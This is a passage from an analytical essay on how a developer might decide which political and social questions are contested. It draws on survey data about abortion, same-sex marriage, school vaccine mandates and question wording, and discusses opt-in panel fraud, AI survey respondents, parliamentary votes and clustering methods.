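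Country lists also take a lot of work. *FINEST* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assembled 19,439 sensitive questions in Korean to test how models answer them. It drew on two Korean datasets and an English one, which supplied about 11% of the questions, and kept questions that were clear, relevant to Korean society and not tied to a particular moment. It did not measure how Koreans divide on these questions, so a developer would still have to find or run the surveys, then do the same for every other country.

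The assistant must also know which country's list to use. The user's language is a poor guide, since people in France, Switzerland and Senegal all speak French. Language can also affect the answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine models on Swiss politics and found that some took different positions depending on the language of the question.

The third policy is to withhold an opinion on any question that divides at least one large population. It protects the most people from an assistant that takes sides against them, but the assistant would withhold its opinion far more often. Swedes would get a balanced answer about same-sex marriage because Americans and Indians disagree about it, and Danes would get one about gun control. The number of such questions would grow as the developer added populations. If each of 20 populations had an independent 10% chance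 of being divided on a question, the chance that at least one was divided would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Countries tend to divide over similar questions, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 10%.

Even this policy can miss disagreement between countries. Large majorities support same-sex marriage in Sweden and oppose it in Nigeria, so neither country is divided on the issue. If they were the only countries, the assistant would be free to take a side. The developer would need to add a test for countries with opposite majorities.

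The best choice probably depends on what the question is about. "Should Denmark relax its gun laws?" concerns Denmark, so the assistant should use Danish opinion even if the user is American. "Is it wrong to own a gun?" isn't about any one country, and there the third policy's caution seems worth its drawbacks. This approach would keep American disputes out of questions about Danish law, and the assistant would rarely need to know where a user lives. "Should gun laws be stricter?" is harder, because the user probably has a country in mind but hasn't named it. The assistant could ask which country, or treat the question as one for everyone.

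### Dividing up a country

Within a country, the way the developer groups people affects the gap but not contention. Pew's April 2024 survey on abortion shows how much the gap can vary. The table gives the percentage of Americans in each group who said that abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

| Division | Groups compared | Legal in all or most cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | No religion and white evangelical Protestants | 86% and 25% | 61 points |
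| Party | Democrats and Republicans | 85% and 41% | 44 points |
| Ethnicity | Black and white | 73% and 60% | 13 points |
| Sex | Women and men | 64% and 61% | 3 points |

Age divided Americans on abortion about as much as ethnicity did. In April 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 26% of adults under 30 thought abortion should be illegal in all or most cases, compared with 39% of older adults. If the threshold for calling a topic contested were a 20-point gap between groups, abortion would be contested when Americans are grouped by religion or party, but not by age, ethnicity or sex.

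The choice of groups hardly matters for abortion, because the question is contested anyway, with a contention of 0.93. It would matter more for a question on which most of the country agrees.

The developer also has to find out who belongs to which group. Party data from iSideWith, a political matching website, is fairly reliable because it comes from users' answers to political questions. But the site estimates ethnicity from users' locations and census data, which Rystrøm thinks leaves plenty of room for error. Such estimates could miss almost everyone in a group that lives scattered among other people.

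### Finding groups in the answers

A developer can group people by their answers, as Polis does, rather than choosing between party and religion. Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, using eight questions from the 2016 American National Election Study. The questions covered abortion, race relations, immigration, welfare, homosexuality, business, guns and income.

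They first put every answer on a scale from −1 to 1, then calculated how similar each pair of people was:

similarity = number of questions − sum of the differences between the two people's answers

Two people who give identical answers score 8. If they agree on seven questions but are at opposite ends of the scale on the eighth, they differ by 2 and score 6. The researchers linked pairs who scored above a cut-off, and lowered the cut-off until at least 80% of people were connected, directly or through others. A cut-off of 7 gave 50,143 links between 2,714 people.

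An algorithm then removed links one at a time, starting with those that lay on the largest number of shortest routes between people. Such links act as bridges, so removing them eventually splits the network. The first split separated only 41 people from the rest. After the algorithm removed another 190 links, the remaining people split into groups of 1,818 and 855. Most Democrats were in the larger group and most Republicans in the smaller one, although the algorithm had no information about party.

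This shows that opinions alone can reveal a division that matters in American politics. Grouping people this way still depends on human judgment, because the researchers chose the eight questions to measure political attitudes. Questions about food, animals or prayer might have produced different groups. The groups also did not simply match the two parties, since they were far from equal in size, while the parties' presidential candidates won similar numbers of votes in 2016.

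The method can also leave out people with unusual opinions. The analysis excluded anyone who skipped any of the eight questions. Of the 3,081 who remained, about 12% were left out of the network because their answers weren't similar enough to those of anyone in it, and the researchers passed over the group of 41 as too small. This is reasonable for describing the main division in American politics, but anyone designing a rule to detect minorities would need to look at these people separately.

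If a program groups people partly by their answers about guns, the groups will tend to differ on guns because of how the program formed them. To avoid this circularity, the developer should leave the gun question out when forming the groups, then measure the gap on it. Dinkelberg and colleagues test how much each question matters by shuffling its answers at random among the respondents and measuring how much less alike the members of each group become.

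Groups that a program finds in opinion data are most useful as a check on the groups the developer chose. If the program keeps finding a group that doesn't match any party, religion or age range, the developer has probably overlooked a division in opinion.

### Legislators' votes

Parliaments record disagreement too, and their records are free, dated and much longer than most surveys. Stray and colleagues suggested using them to identify controversial issues in other countries. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected votes from three countries to test models' political leanings.

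| Country | Years | Proposals | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 |
| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 |
| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 |

Researchers often test models with voting quizzes, which have only about 20 to 65 statements chosen by experts. Chen and colleagues gathered votes in bulk over a fixed period, which left them less room to select topics. They kept only the part of each Dutch or Norwegian motion that proposes an action, since the introduction often contains arguments.

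They coded a party's vote as 1 for and −1 against, and an abstention in Spain as 0. This is enough to place parties on a political map. From the votes alone, they could recover between 81% and 97% of the variation in experts' ratings of the parties. But this coding gives each party only one position per vote. For Spain, they reduced more than 270,000 individual votes to the majority position in each party, which hides any members who voted against their party.

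Voters divide differently from the politicians they elect. Suppose a party with 55% of the seats votes for a proposal and a party with 45% votes against it, so contention in parliament is 0.99. If 90% of the first party's voters and 80% of the second's support the proposal, then 85.5% of the public supports it and contention among the public is only 0.50. The second party may have voted against it to embarrass the government, or because of a detail its voters have never heard of.

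Parties can also agree on something that divides their voters. Even when politicians and voters are both divided, most politicians can be on one side and most voters on the other. In 1981, France's parliament abolished the death penalty, although polls showed that most French people wanted to keep it.

Referendums avoid this problem because the public votes on the proposal itself. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* used Switzerland's 48 federal votes between March 2021 and March 2026, and found that models looked more centrist on these concrete proposals than on abstract political statements. Voters could show a similar difference, since someone may support a principle but dislike the law that applies it. A referendum has no sampling error, but it leaves out people who don't vote, and few countries hold nearly as many as Switzerland.

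Legislators' votes are better for finding questions than for classifying them. If parties repeatedly clash over a topic that isn't in the bank of survey items, the developer should find or commission a survey on it.

### Small groups and sampling error

The more finely a developer divides people, the fewer respondents there are in each group. The usual margin of error on the gap between two groups is

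margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people surveyed in each. With 250 people in each group and both shares near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √0.002, or about 9 points either way. A measured gap of 12 points could therefore reflect a real gap of 3 points or 21.

The margin of error is much larger for small minorities. A group that makes up 1% of the population has about 20 members in a sample of 2,000 people. If half of them answer yes, the margin of error is about 22 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 385 members of the group, and therefore an overall sample of about 38,500.

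Unanimity among 20 people is also weaker evidence than it looks. The formula gives a margin of error of zero when all 20 say yes, but if only 86% of the larger group would say yes, a random sample of 20 would still all say yes about one time in twenty.

Comparing many groups creates false gaps. Suppose a survey includes 100 people from each of ten groups, and every group is in fact evenly split on a question. Chance alone will typically put the highest and lowest groups about 15 points apart. Under a rule based on the largest gap, almost every question would appear to divide the groups.

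If a developer required strong evidence before counting a gap, a group of 20 respondents would almost never affect the list. It would be fairer to use the survey to spot a possible gap and then interview more people from that group. Combining several years of surveys is cheaper, but it works only if opinion hasn't changed much over those years.

Pollsters also use weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose 70% of respondents are graduates, compared with 40% of the population. If 80% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates answer yes, the raw result is 71%. The weighted result is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62%, which raises contention from 0.82 to 0.94.

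Weighting corrects the imbalance between graduates and non-graduates but makes the survey less precise. Because the weighted survey relies so heavily on the 300 non-graduates, it is about as precise as one with 700 respondents. Weighting also can't correct for differences within a category between people who answer surveys and people who don't. If the non-graduates who answer are unusually interested in politics, giving them more weight won't make them typical. Similarly, doubling the weight of 20 people from a minority gives the group its proper influence on the total but adds no information about what its members think.

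### Opt-in panels and AI respondents

Developers can reach more people from small groups cheaply through opt-in online panels, which anyone can join to answer surveys for small rewards. But these panels are least reliable for some of the groups that developers would most want to use them for.

In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". The Pew Research Center then put the question, with the same wording, to 5,140 members of its panel, whom it recruits by mail from randomly chosen addresses. Only 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. The opt-in poll also found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion, compared with 23% in Pew's survey.

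Errors this large could change the list. Using the opt-in figure instead of Pew's raises contention among young adults from 0.71 to 1.00 on abortion and from 0.12 to 0.64 on the Holocaust. The rule should keep the Holocaust off the list anyway because whether it happened is a question of fact, but the same error on a question of value could make near-unanimous opinion look disputed.

In a 2023 study, the Pew Research Center found that errors in opt-in surveys were on average nearly twice as large for young people and Hispanic people as for the whole population. Pew attributes such results to "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys for the money and may lie about who they are. In a 2022 opt-in survey, 24% of people who said they were Hispanic also said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew's researchers think bogus respondents claim to be young or Hispanic to qualify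 for more surveys. Weighting can make the errors worse, because a pollster who is short of young people will give extra weight to everyone who claims to be young.

Bogus respondents also tend to answer yes to everything. If 5% of a group's real members would answer yes to a question, contention is 0.19. If one in ten of the group's supposed members is bogus and always says yes, the measured share rises to 14.5% and contention to 0.50.

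*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of removing bogus respondents from an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans. Trap questions, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station, flagged 18% of the sample. A commercial screening service flagged nearly half. Matching names and addresses to voter records excluded 64%.

Before any screening, 7% of people answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions. Trap questions reduced this to 1% and the screening service reduced it to 2%, but matching to voter records raised it to 12%. People who refused to give their names were mostly genuine respondents who cared about their privacy, so matching threw out many of the best answers. Trap questions seem worth using, but after Mercer used them, 7% of written answers were still irrelevant, gibberish or otherwise suspect, down from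 12%.

AI systems could make screening much harder. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that completed surveys in the character of an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Westwood also looked at seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Adding between 10 and 52 AI respondents that favoured one candidate would have changed who was ahead.

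A list of contested questions would be vulnerable in the same way near its threshold. If 88% of 1,600 people answer yes, contention is 0.42. About 50 fake respondents who all answered no would raise it to 0.50.

Westwood showed what an AI respondent can do, but not how many there are. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI respondents on seven platforms. They used five tests that only 2.4% of people failed when they took the survey in person. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, between about 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which has since stopped accepting new customers. The samples were small, with 100 respondents on Mechanical Turk, and some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text.

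The tests caught every AI agent that had only simple instructions. One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, escaped detection. But it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 reward. That would deter someone who wanted the money, but not necessarily someone who wanted to change the survey's results.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the danger and confuses separate risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but Zhang and colleagues' low figure for Prolific gives the reply some independent support. The evidence so far suggests that the choice of platform matters a lot and human fraud is at least as urgent a problem as AI.

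Surveys that choose people at random are much safer. The Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts could in theory earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, but only about $22 from Pew's own panel, where each person has one account and gets fewer than two surveys a month. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the problem almost disappears when interviewers meet people face to face, as they do for parts of the General Social Survey and the American National Election Study.

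The Holocaust poll doesn't show that every opt-in survey is worse for every group and topic, according to Good Authority, a political science website. A developer could reasonably use a well-screened opt-in survey to confirm that a large population is evenly divided, since a few per cent of bad answers won't change that result. Random samples are worth the extra money for small groups and for questions near the threshold.

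Replacing respondents with simulated ones would be a poor way to save that money. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that AI-generated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Under this rule, exaggerating differences would inflate the gap, and making answers look nearly universal would lower contention. Developers should also be careful with the method described earlier, in which a model predicts how each group differs from the whole population. Before relying on such a prediction, a developer should compare the model's past predictions for that group with interviews of its real members.

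## How much does the wording of a survey question change the result?

Even a survey of the right people can mislead because of its wording. According to the AP-NORC Center's *Inequality* (2015), 49% of Americans in 2014 thought the country was spending too much on "welfare", but only 12% thought the same about "assistance to the poor". A rule that classifies questions by measured disagreement could treat the two wordings very differently.

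### What 817 German questions show

Teney and colleagues suspected that researchers find little polarization in Europe partly because they reuse the same very general survey items. To see which kinds of items divide people, they analyzed 817 political items that Civey, a German polling company, had put to its online panel between January and October 2022. About 5,000 people answered each item on a five-point scale. Teney and colleagues scored the answers with the agreement index, where −1 is the most divided result possible.

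Only about 20% of the items scored below zero, and the lowest score was −0.55. An item can score above zero and still have high contention, as in the milder carbon tax example, so these scores alone don't show that an assistant could give its opinion on the other 80%.

Teney and colleagues classed 85 survey items as highly abstract because they concerned general principles or whole areas of policy, such as "Does Islam belong to Germany?" These items divided people less than the others. Very concrete items, such as whether Germany should recognise Jerusalem as Israel's capital, were no more divisive than items about broader policies. The researchers think abstract items were less divisive because people share goals, such as reducing poverty, but disagree about how to reach them.

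Survey items that mentioned a burden on individuals, such as a tax or a ban, divided people more than other items did. Items that mentioned a benefit were no more or less divisive than the rest. This fits the finding that people react more strongly to losses than to gains. The researchers classified items by their exact words and acknowledge that a pollster could describe most policies either way. For example, a question about a new tax could mention the money it takes from taxpayers or the public services it funds.

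Items were also more divisive if newspapers had covered the topic heavily in the previous week. People agreed more on the 67 items about cultural issues, such as gender and ethnic minorities, than on other items, although the researchers had expected the cultural items to be especially divisive. The most divisive topics were the environment, Europe and health.

These results don't come from a random sample, because Civey's panel members sign themselves up. The scores are pooled, so they don't show whether parties or religions differ. Covid and the war in Ukraine dominated German politics that year, although the main findings held after the researchers accounted for items on those two subjects. The biggest limit for a developer is that the items differed in topic as well as wording, so the study shows which kinds of items tend to divide people, but not how rewording an item would change the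 responses.

### Goals and policies

Suppose 90% of people in a country agree that inequality should fall, but only 55% want a higher top rate of income tax. Contention is 0.36 for the goal and 0.99 for the tax. If a user asks, "Should we tax the rich more to reduce inequality?" and the program matches the question to the survey item about the goal, the assistant will give its opinion on a tax that divides the country almost evenly.

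The matching test from earlier should prevent this, because plenty of people who want less inequality oppose higher taxes. But a conversation can also move from one level to the other, as when a user asks about inequality, gets the assistant's opinion, and then asks what the government should do about it. The assistant would then have to start withholding its opinion, and what it had already said might hint at an answer.

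A developer can't assume that people agree on general questions, though. In 2014, 46% of Americans thought the government should reduce income differences and 37% thought it should not concern itself with them. The question's wording may have contributed to this division, since it gave higher taxes on wealthy families as an example of what the government might do.

People sometimes disagree more on a general question than on specific policies. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In another survey that year, 80% wanted labels on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, audio or videos of real people or events. The survey bank therefore needs separate items for the general question and for each policy that users often ask about.

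### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The two wordings about poverty come from an experiment in the General Social Survey. The survey has tested different wordings of its questions on government spending since 1984, when it gave three versions to random thirds of its respondents (Smith 2006). Because the survey assigns the versions at random, the wording is the only systematic difference between the groups.

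*Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) reports results for five pairs of wordings. The table gives the percentage of people in 2018 who said the country was spending too little. The contention scores are additional calculations that treat everyone else as disagreeing.

| First wording | Too little | Contention | Second wording | Too little | Contention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
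| Assistance to the poor | 73% | 0.78 | Welfare | 24% | 0.72 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | 55% | 0.99 | Assistance to big cities | 22% | 0.68 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | 69% | 0.85 | Law enforcement | 54% | 0.99 |
| Improving the condition of Blacks | 57% | 0.98 | Assistance to Blacks | 49% | 1.00 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | 71% | 0.83 | Drug rehabilitation | 66% | 0.90 |

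The effect of wording ranges from 5 points for drugs to about 50 for poverty. The difference for poverty was consistently large, at between 39 and 50 points in every survey from 1984 to 2018. Smith and Son suggest that people like the idea of helping those with low incomes, but many see welfare as a failed programme. They also think spending is more popular when it is described as achieving a result, such as halting crime.

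Switching from "assistance to the poor" to "welfare" has the largest of these effects, turning a large majority into a small minority. But contention only falls from 0.78 to 0.72, because it doesn't depend on which side is larger. With a threshold of 0.5, all ten wordings are contested.

The wording matters more if the user asks whether the country spends too much. In the 2014 figures, contention is 1.00 for welfare and 0.42 for assistance to the poor, so an assistant would withhold its opinion on the first and could give it on the second. The gap between the parties also shrinks, from 37 points for welfare (72% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said the country spent too much) to 16 points for assistance to the poor (21% and 5%).

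A developer should keep both versions of the survey question and match each user's question to the closer one, rather than treat one wording as right and the other as biased. "Welfare" brings particular programmes to mind, and a user who asks about welfare may well be thinking of them.

### When people can choose "both"

A question with only two options can make people look more divided than they are. Friedman's *How polling can stop making America's polarization problem worse* compares two polls from the summer of 2021. The first asked Americans whether they were more concerned with making sure that everyone who wants to vote can, or that nobody who is ineligible votes. 85% of Democrats chose access and 72% of Republicans chose security, so the parties were at least 57 points apart.

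The second poll asked people for their biggest priority and let them choose preventing fraud, making voting easy, or both. This time, 64% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans chose both.

Friedman concludes that the first poll offered a false choice. That seems right for someone who just wants well-run elections, but two people who choose "both" may still disagree about whether voters should have to show identification, because that policy may require giving up some of one goal for the other. The comparison is also loose, since different pollsters asked different questions a month apart. Friedman also used to run Public Agenda, which co-sponsored the second poll.

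The "both" result mainly helps an assistant answer broad questions. If a user asks whether access or security matters more, the assistant could reasonably reply that most people in both parties want both. For a question about a particular voting law, it would need a survey item on that law. Friedman mentions that Americans also agree on some concrete proposals, such as paper backups for electronic voting machines, so these items won't always be contested.

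### When people hear the arguments first

Ordinary polls often ask about policies that people have hardly thought about. The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland, instead gives people a briefing and has them judge arguments for and against a proposal before they answer. Experts on both sides review the material. The program expects the resulting opinions to be more stable because people have already heard the other side.

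The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes one such survey of 1,202 adults in 2025. In 2026, the program simply asked people in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts whether they favoured or opposed each of a similar set of proposals. It published the questionnaire as *Common Ground in the Battleground?*. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) gives the range of support across those states and districts.

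| Proposal | In favour after a briefing, 2025 | In favour without arguments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test new AI programs that make important decisions | 79% | 71–85% |
| Let the government audit such programs already in use | 78% | 58–77% |
| Label deepfakes | 80% | 82–91% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 77–88% |
| Seek a treaty banning autonomous weapons | 74% | 69–84% |

Hearing the arguments made no obvious difference, except perhaps to support for audits. The comparison is rough because the wording changed slightly, almost a year had passed, and the second survey covered particular states and districts instead of the whole country. The party results in the 2025 survey differed by no more than 5 points on any of the five proposals.

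These proposals were unlikely to show a large effect anyway. According to Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the program chose them for its 2026 questions because earlier surveys with briefings had found support for them in both parties. So the project's count of 106 policies backed by majorities of both Democrats and Republicans doesn't show how often Americans agree on policy in general.

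A majority in both parties is also a much weaker standard than low contention. The program calls 80% support overwhelming, but that gives a contention of 0.64. Majorities of both Democrats (75%) and Republicans (58%) support military aid to Ukraine, but overall support is 65%, which gives a contention of 0.91. An assistant that gave its opinion whenever majorities of both parties agreed would contradict about a third of the country on Ukraine.

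Discussion can have a larger effect on divisive issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, reports on *America in One Room*, a 2019 experiment that brought more than 500 voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major issues. The voters and a control group answered the same questions. Democrats and Republicans had been extremely polarized on 26 of the proposals they were asked about, and after the weekend they were closer on 22 of them. But according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), people ultimately returned to their old views.

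A developer therefore has to decide whether to count the opinions people ordinarily hold or those they form after briefings and discussion. Ordinary opinions seem the better choice, because the aim is to avoid taking sides against large numbers of users, and most users won't have spent a weekend discussing the question. Briefings are more useful for unfamiliar policies, where an ordinary poll may record little more than a first reaction to the wording.

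### Answers that show party loyalty

Some people may use a survey to support their party instead of reporting what they believe. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues tested this with factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, such as how the economy had changed under a particular president. They offered some people small payments for correct answers, which cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When they also paid people to admit they didn't know, the gap was about 80% smaller than it was without payments.

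The payments suggest that many people either knew the less flattering answer or knew that they weren't sure. Some may instead have guessed which answer the researchers would count as correct, without believing it.

Researchers can't test opinions on whether a carbon tax is a good idea by paying people for correct answers, since there is no agreed correct answer. People might still exaggerate their opinions out of loyalty, especially if a question names a politician or party. A developer could check for this by randomly splitting a sample in half and showing both halves the same proposal, with the name included for only one half. The developer could then use the version without the name unless the user's question includes it.

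Insincere answers can still help a developer decide where an assistant should withhold opinions. People who say they oppose a policy because the other party supports it may also see an assistant that favours the policy as siding with that party. Party loyalty in survey answers is therefore a reason to doubt how deeply people disagree, but a weaker reason to let the assistant take a side.

### Models also answer differently

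The choice of questions also matters when researchers measure models' opinions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compares how models answer Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, with how the same models vote on 48 real referendum proposals.

For each of eight leading models, the study calculates the correlation between how far right a party is and how much the model agrees with it. A negative figure means the model agrees more with parties on the left. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums, where most models agreed most with parties in the centre and centre-right. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre party on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referendums.

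Part of this shift may come from a general tendency to reject change. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommended change more often, so a model that rejects nearly everything will disagree with them more often.

The study has only eight usable models for this comparison, and Smartvote uses a four-point scale while the referendums required a yes or no. The study checks that the change of scale can't by itself reverse the pattern, but it can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behaviour. The two sets of questions also cover different proposals. Smartvote's questions aren't very abstract, since one is about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

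Still, the results are a good reason not to judge an assistant by one questionnaire. A company might test its assistant on general statements, find no sign that it takes sides, and miss opinions it gives when users ask about actual laws. Tests of whether an assistant follows the rule should include both general statements and questions about actual laws.

### Several wordings for each issue

The most direct remedy is to ask about each issue in several wordings and randomly assign people to one of them. Some versions could mention drawbacks and others benefits, and some could add a "both" option where that makes sense.

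Testing several wordings can be expensive. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 answers to an item on each of 1,000 issues, and each person answers 40 items. One wording per issue requires 25,000 people, and four wordings require 100,000. The developer could instead split the original 1,000 answers among the four wordings, but each result would be less precise. For an item with 85% agreement, the margin of error would rise from about 2 points to more than 4, so contention could be anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.63. Surveys with briefings cost even more, because someone has to write the arguments and get experts on each side to check them.

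It would be better to keep the results for different wordings separate, and use the wording closest to the user's question, than to average them. Averaging the 49% who thought the country spent too much on welfare with the 12% who thought it spent too much on assistance to the poor gives about 30%, which describes opinion on neither. If several wordings are equally close and their results fall on different sides of the threshold, the assistant should withhold its opinion. It would then withhold more often, but giving an opinion isn't safe when a question looks settled under only one of several fair wordings.

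Extra wordings are most valuable for items that seem just settled enough for the assistant to give its opinion, so the developer doesn't need to test every issue equally. With a contention threshold of 0.5, an item with 88% agreement would become contested if a new wording moved opinion by only 3 points, which is less than the difference between the wordings in any of Smith and Son's five pairs. An evenly divided item would become settled only if opinion moved by about 35 points, and only the wordings about poverty differed by that much.

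## What happens when public opinion changes, or is changed on purpose?

Even a well-worded survey describes opinion only at the time people answered it. On some questions, American opinion has changed enough within a few years to affect whether an assistant should withhold its view.

### Same-sex marriage, 1996 to 2026

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid (Gallup, 2026). The table gives the percentage in favour. The contention scores are additional calculations that count everyone else as opposed.

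| Year | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Contention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | 33% | 16% | 17 points | 0.79 |
| 2015 | 60% | 76% | 37% | 39 points | 0.96 |
| 2016 | 61% | 79% | 40% | 39 points | 0.95 |
| 2017 | 64% | 74% | 47% | 27 points | 0.92 |
| 2021 | 70% | 83% | 55% | 28 points | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 71% | 87% | 55% | 32 points | 0.82 |
| 2024 | 69% | 83% | 46% | 37 points | 0.86 |
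| 2025 | 68% | 88% | 41% | 47 points | 0.87 |
| 2026 | 65% | 87% | 37% | 50 points | 0.91 |

With a contention threshold of 0.5, or even 0.7, the question is contested in all of these years. The assistant would have withheld its opinion throughout, even as Americans went from 68% against same-sex marriage to 71% in favour. Only a much laxer threshold would have changed the classification. At 0.85, which corresponds to a majority of about 69%, the question would have been settled in 1996, contested by 1999, settled again from 2021 to 2023 and contested again from 2024.

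The recent fall in U.S. support for same-sex marriage is a good reason not to classify questions by where opinion seems to be heading. Gallup's *Record-High 70% in U.S. Support Same-Sex Marriage* (2021) described the trend as an example of how views can shift quickly and create "a new consensus". Support had risen by 26 points since 2010, and at that pace it would have reached 85% in about 2027. Instead, it peaked at 71% and has fallen to 65%. Opinion may still settle, as it did on interracial marriage. Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.* (2024) said that growth should resume in the coming decades if younger Americans keep their views.

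Between 2021 and 2026, overall support for same-sex marriage fell by 5 points, while the gap between Democrats and Republicans grew by 22. The 47-point gap in 2025 was already the largest on record, according to Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling*. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows that most of the recent change has been among Republicans, though independents' support also dropped by 6 points.

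A rule based on party majorities would have changed its classification of same-sex marriage several times. In 1996, most supporters of both parties opposed it. Most Democrats have supported it since 2004. Most Republicans also supported it in 2021 and 2022, but Republican support then fell below half again.

A rule based on the size of the gap would have switched too. With a 30-point threshold, it would have classed the question as contested in 2016, settled in 2017 and 2021, and contested again in 2022. Metro Weekly noted in its report on the 2017 poll that Democrats' support had dropped by 5 points in a year. Some of that drop may have been chance. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people for each poll, and if 300 of them belong to each party, the margin of error on the gap is at least 7 points.

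Changes in how pollsters ask a question can also look like changes in opinion. In May 2004, Gallup found 42% in favour of same-sex marriage after asking other questions about gay rights. In July, without those earlier questions, it found 32%. A developer who compared the two polls might conclude that support had fallen by ten percentage points in two months.

### School vaccine requirements

Opinion on school vaccine requirements moved the other way, from broad agreement to division. *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pula, 2025) reports four Pew Research Center surveys on the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The table shows how many people thought public schools should require the vaccine for healthy children. The alternative was to let parents decide, even if that put others at risk.

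| Date | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Contention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 82% | 83% | 79% | 4 points | 0.59 |
| October 2019 | 82% | 86% | 79% | 7 points | 0.59 |
| March 2023 | 70% | 85% | 57% | 28 points | 0.84 |
| October 2025 | 69% | 86% | 52% | 34 points | 0.86 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the question was settled in 2016 and 2019 but contested by 2023. An assistant could have said in 2019 that schools should require the vaccine, but would have had to withhold that opinion four years later. With a threshold of 0.5, the question was contested all along, since 82% falls just short of the majority required.

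The change affects what the assistant says about the policy. It doesn't affect what the assistant says about whether MMR prevents measles, because the rule doesn't cover questions of fact. Whether the state should make parents vaccinate their children also depends on how much weight people give to parents' freedom and other children's safety. Someone can trust the vaccine and oppose the requirement, and many Republicans apparently do. In 2025, 78% of them thought the benefits of MMR outweighed the risks, but only 52% favoured requiring it.

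Other polls give different results for the same change. *One Year In* (2026), from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found 77% in favour of school requirements in the spring, which gives a contention of 0.71, almost exactly on the line. *What polls show about Americans' views on childhood vaccine mandates*, from AM 920 The Answer, compares two polls about whether the government should require childhood vaccination at all, in which support fell from 81% in 1991 to about half in 2024.

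Opinion may still be changing. In October, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) reported high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines among supporters of both parties. It also noted that President Trump had recently issued an executive order calling for changes to the recommended vaccines, including splitting MMR into three separate injections. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) found a slight recovery in November, though attitudes were still less favourable than in earlier decades.

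### When many questions change together

Same-sex marriage and vaccines could be exceptions, so it helps to look at many questions. Young and colleagues examined 14 questions on social issues, economic issues and inequality between Black and white Americans, using ten rounds of the American National Election Studies from 1988 to 2024.

They first filled in missing answers by estimation and put all the questions on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, the method Polis uses to map opinions, to reduce each person's answers to a position in three dimensions. Finally, they divided people into two groups by k-means clustering. In its basic form, the method works like this:

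1. Choose two points at random as the centres of the groups.
2. Assign each person to the nearer centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

Because the result can depend on the starting points, they ran the procedure from 1,000 random starts. They then measured three things using the original answers, scored from 0 to 1.

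- **Separation** is the distance between the two groups' average answers, averaged over all the questions. If the groups average 0.2 and 0.6 on one question and 0.3 and 0.5 on another, the distances are 0.4 and 0.2, and separation is 0.3.
- **Dispersion** is the average distance between people's answers and their own group's average. The lower it is, the more cohesive the groups are.
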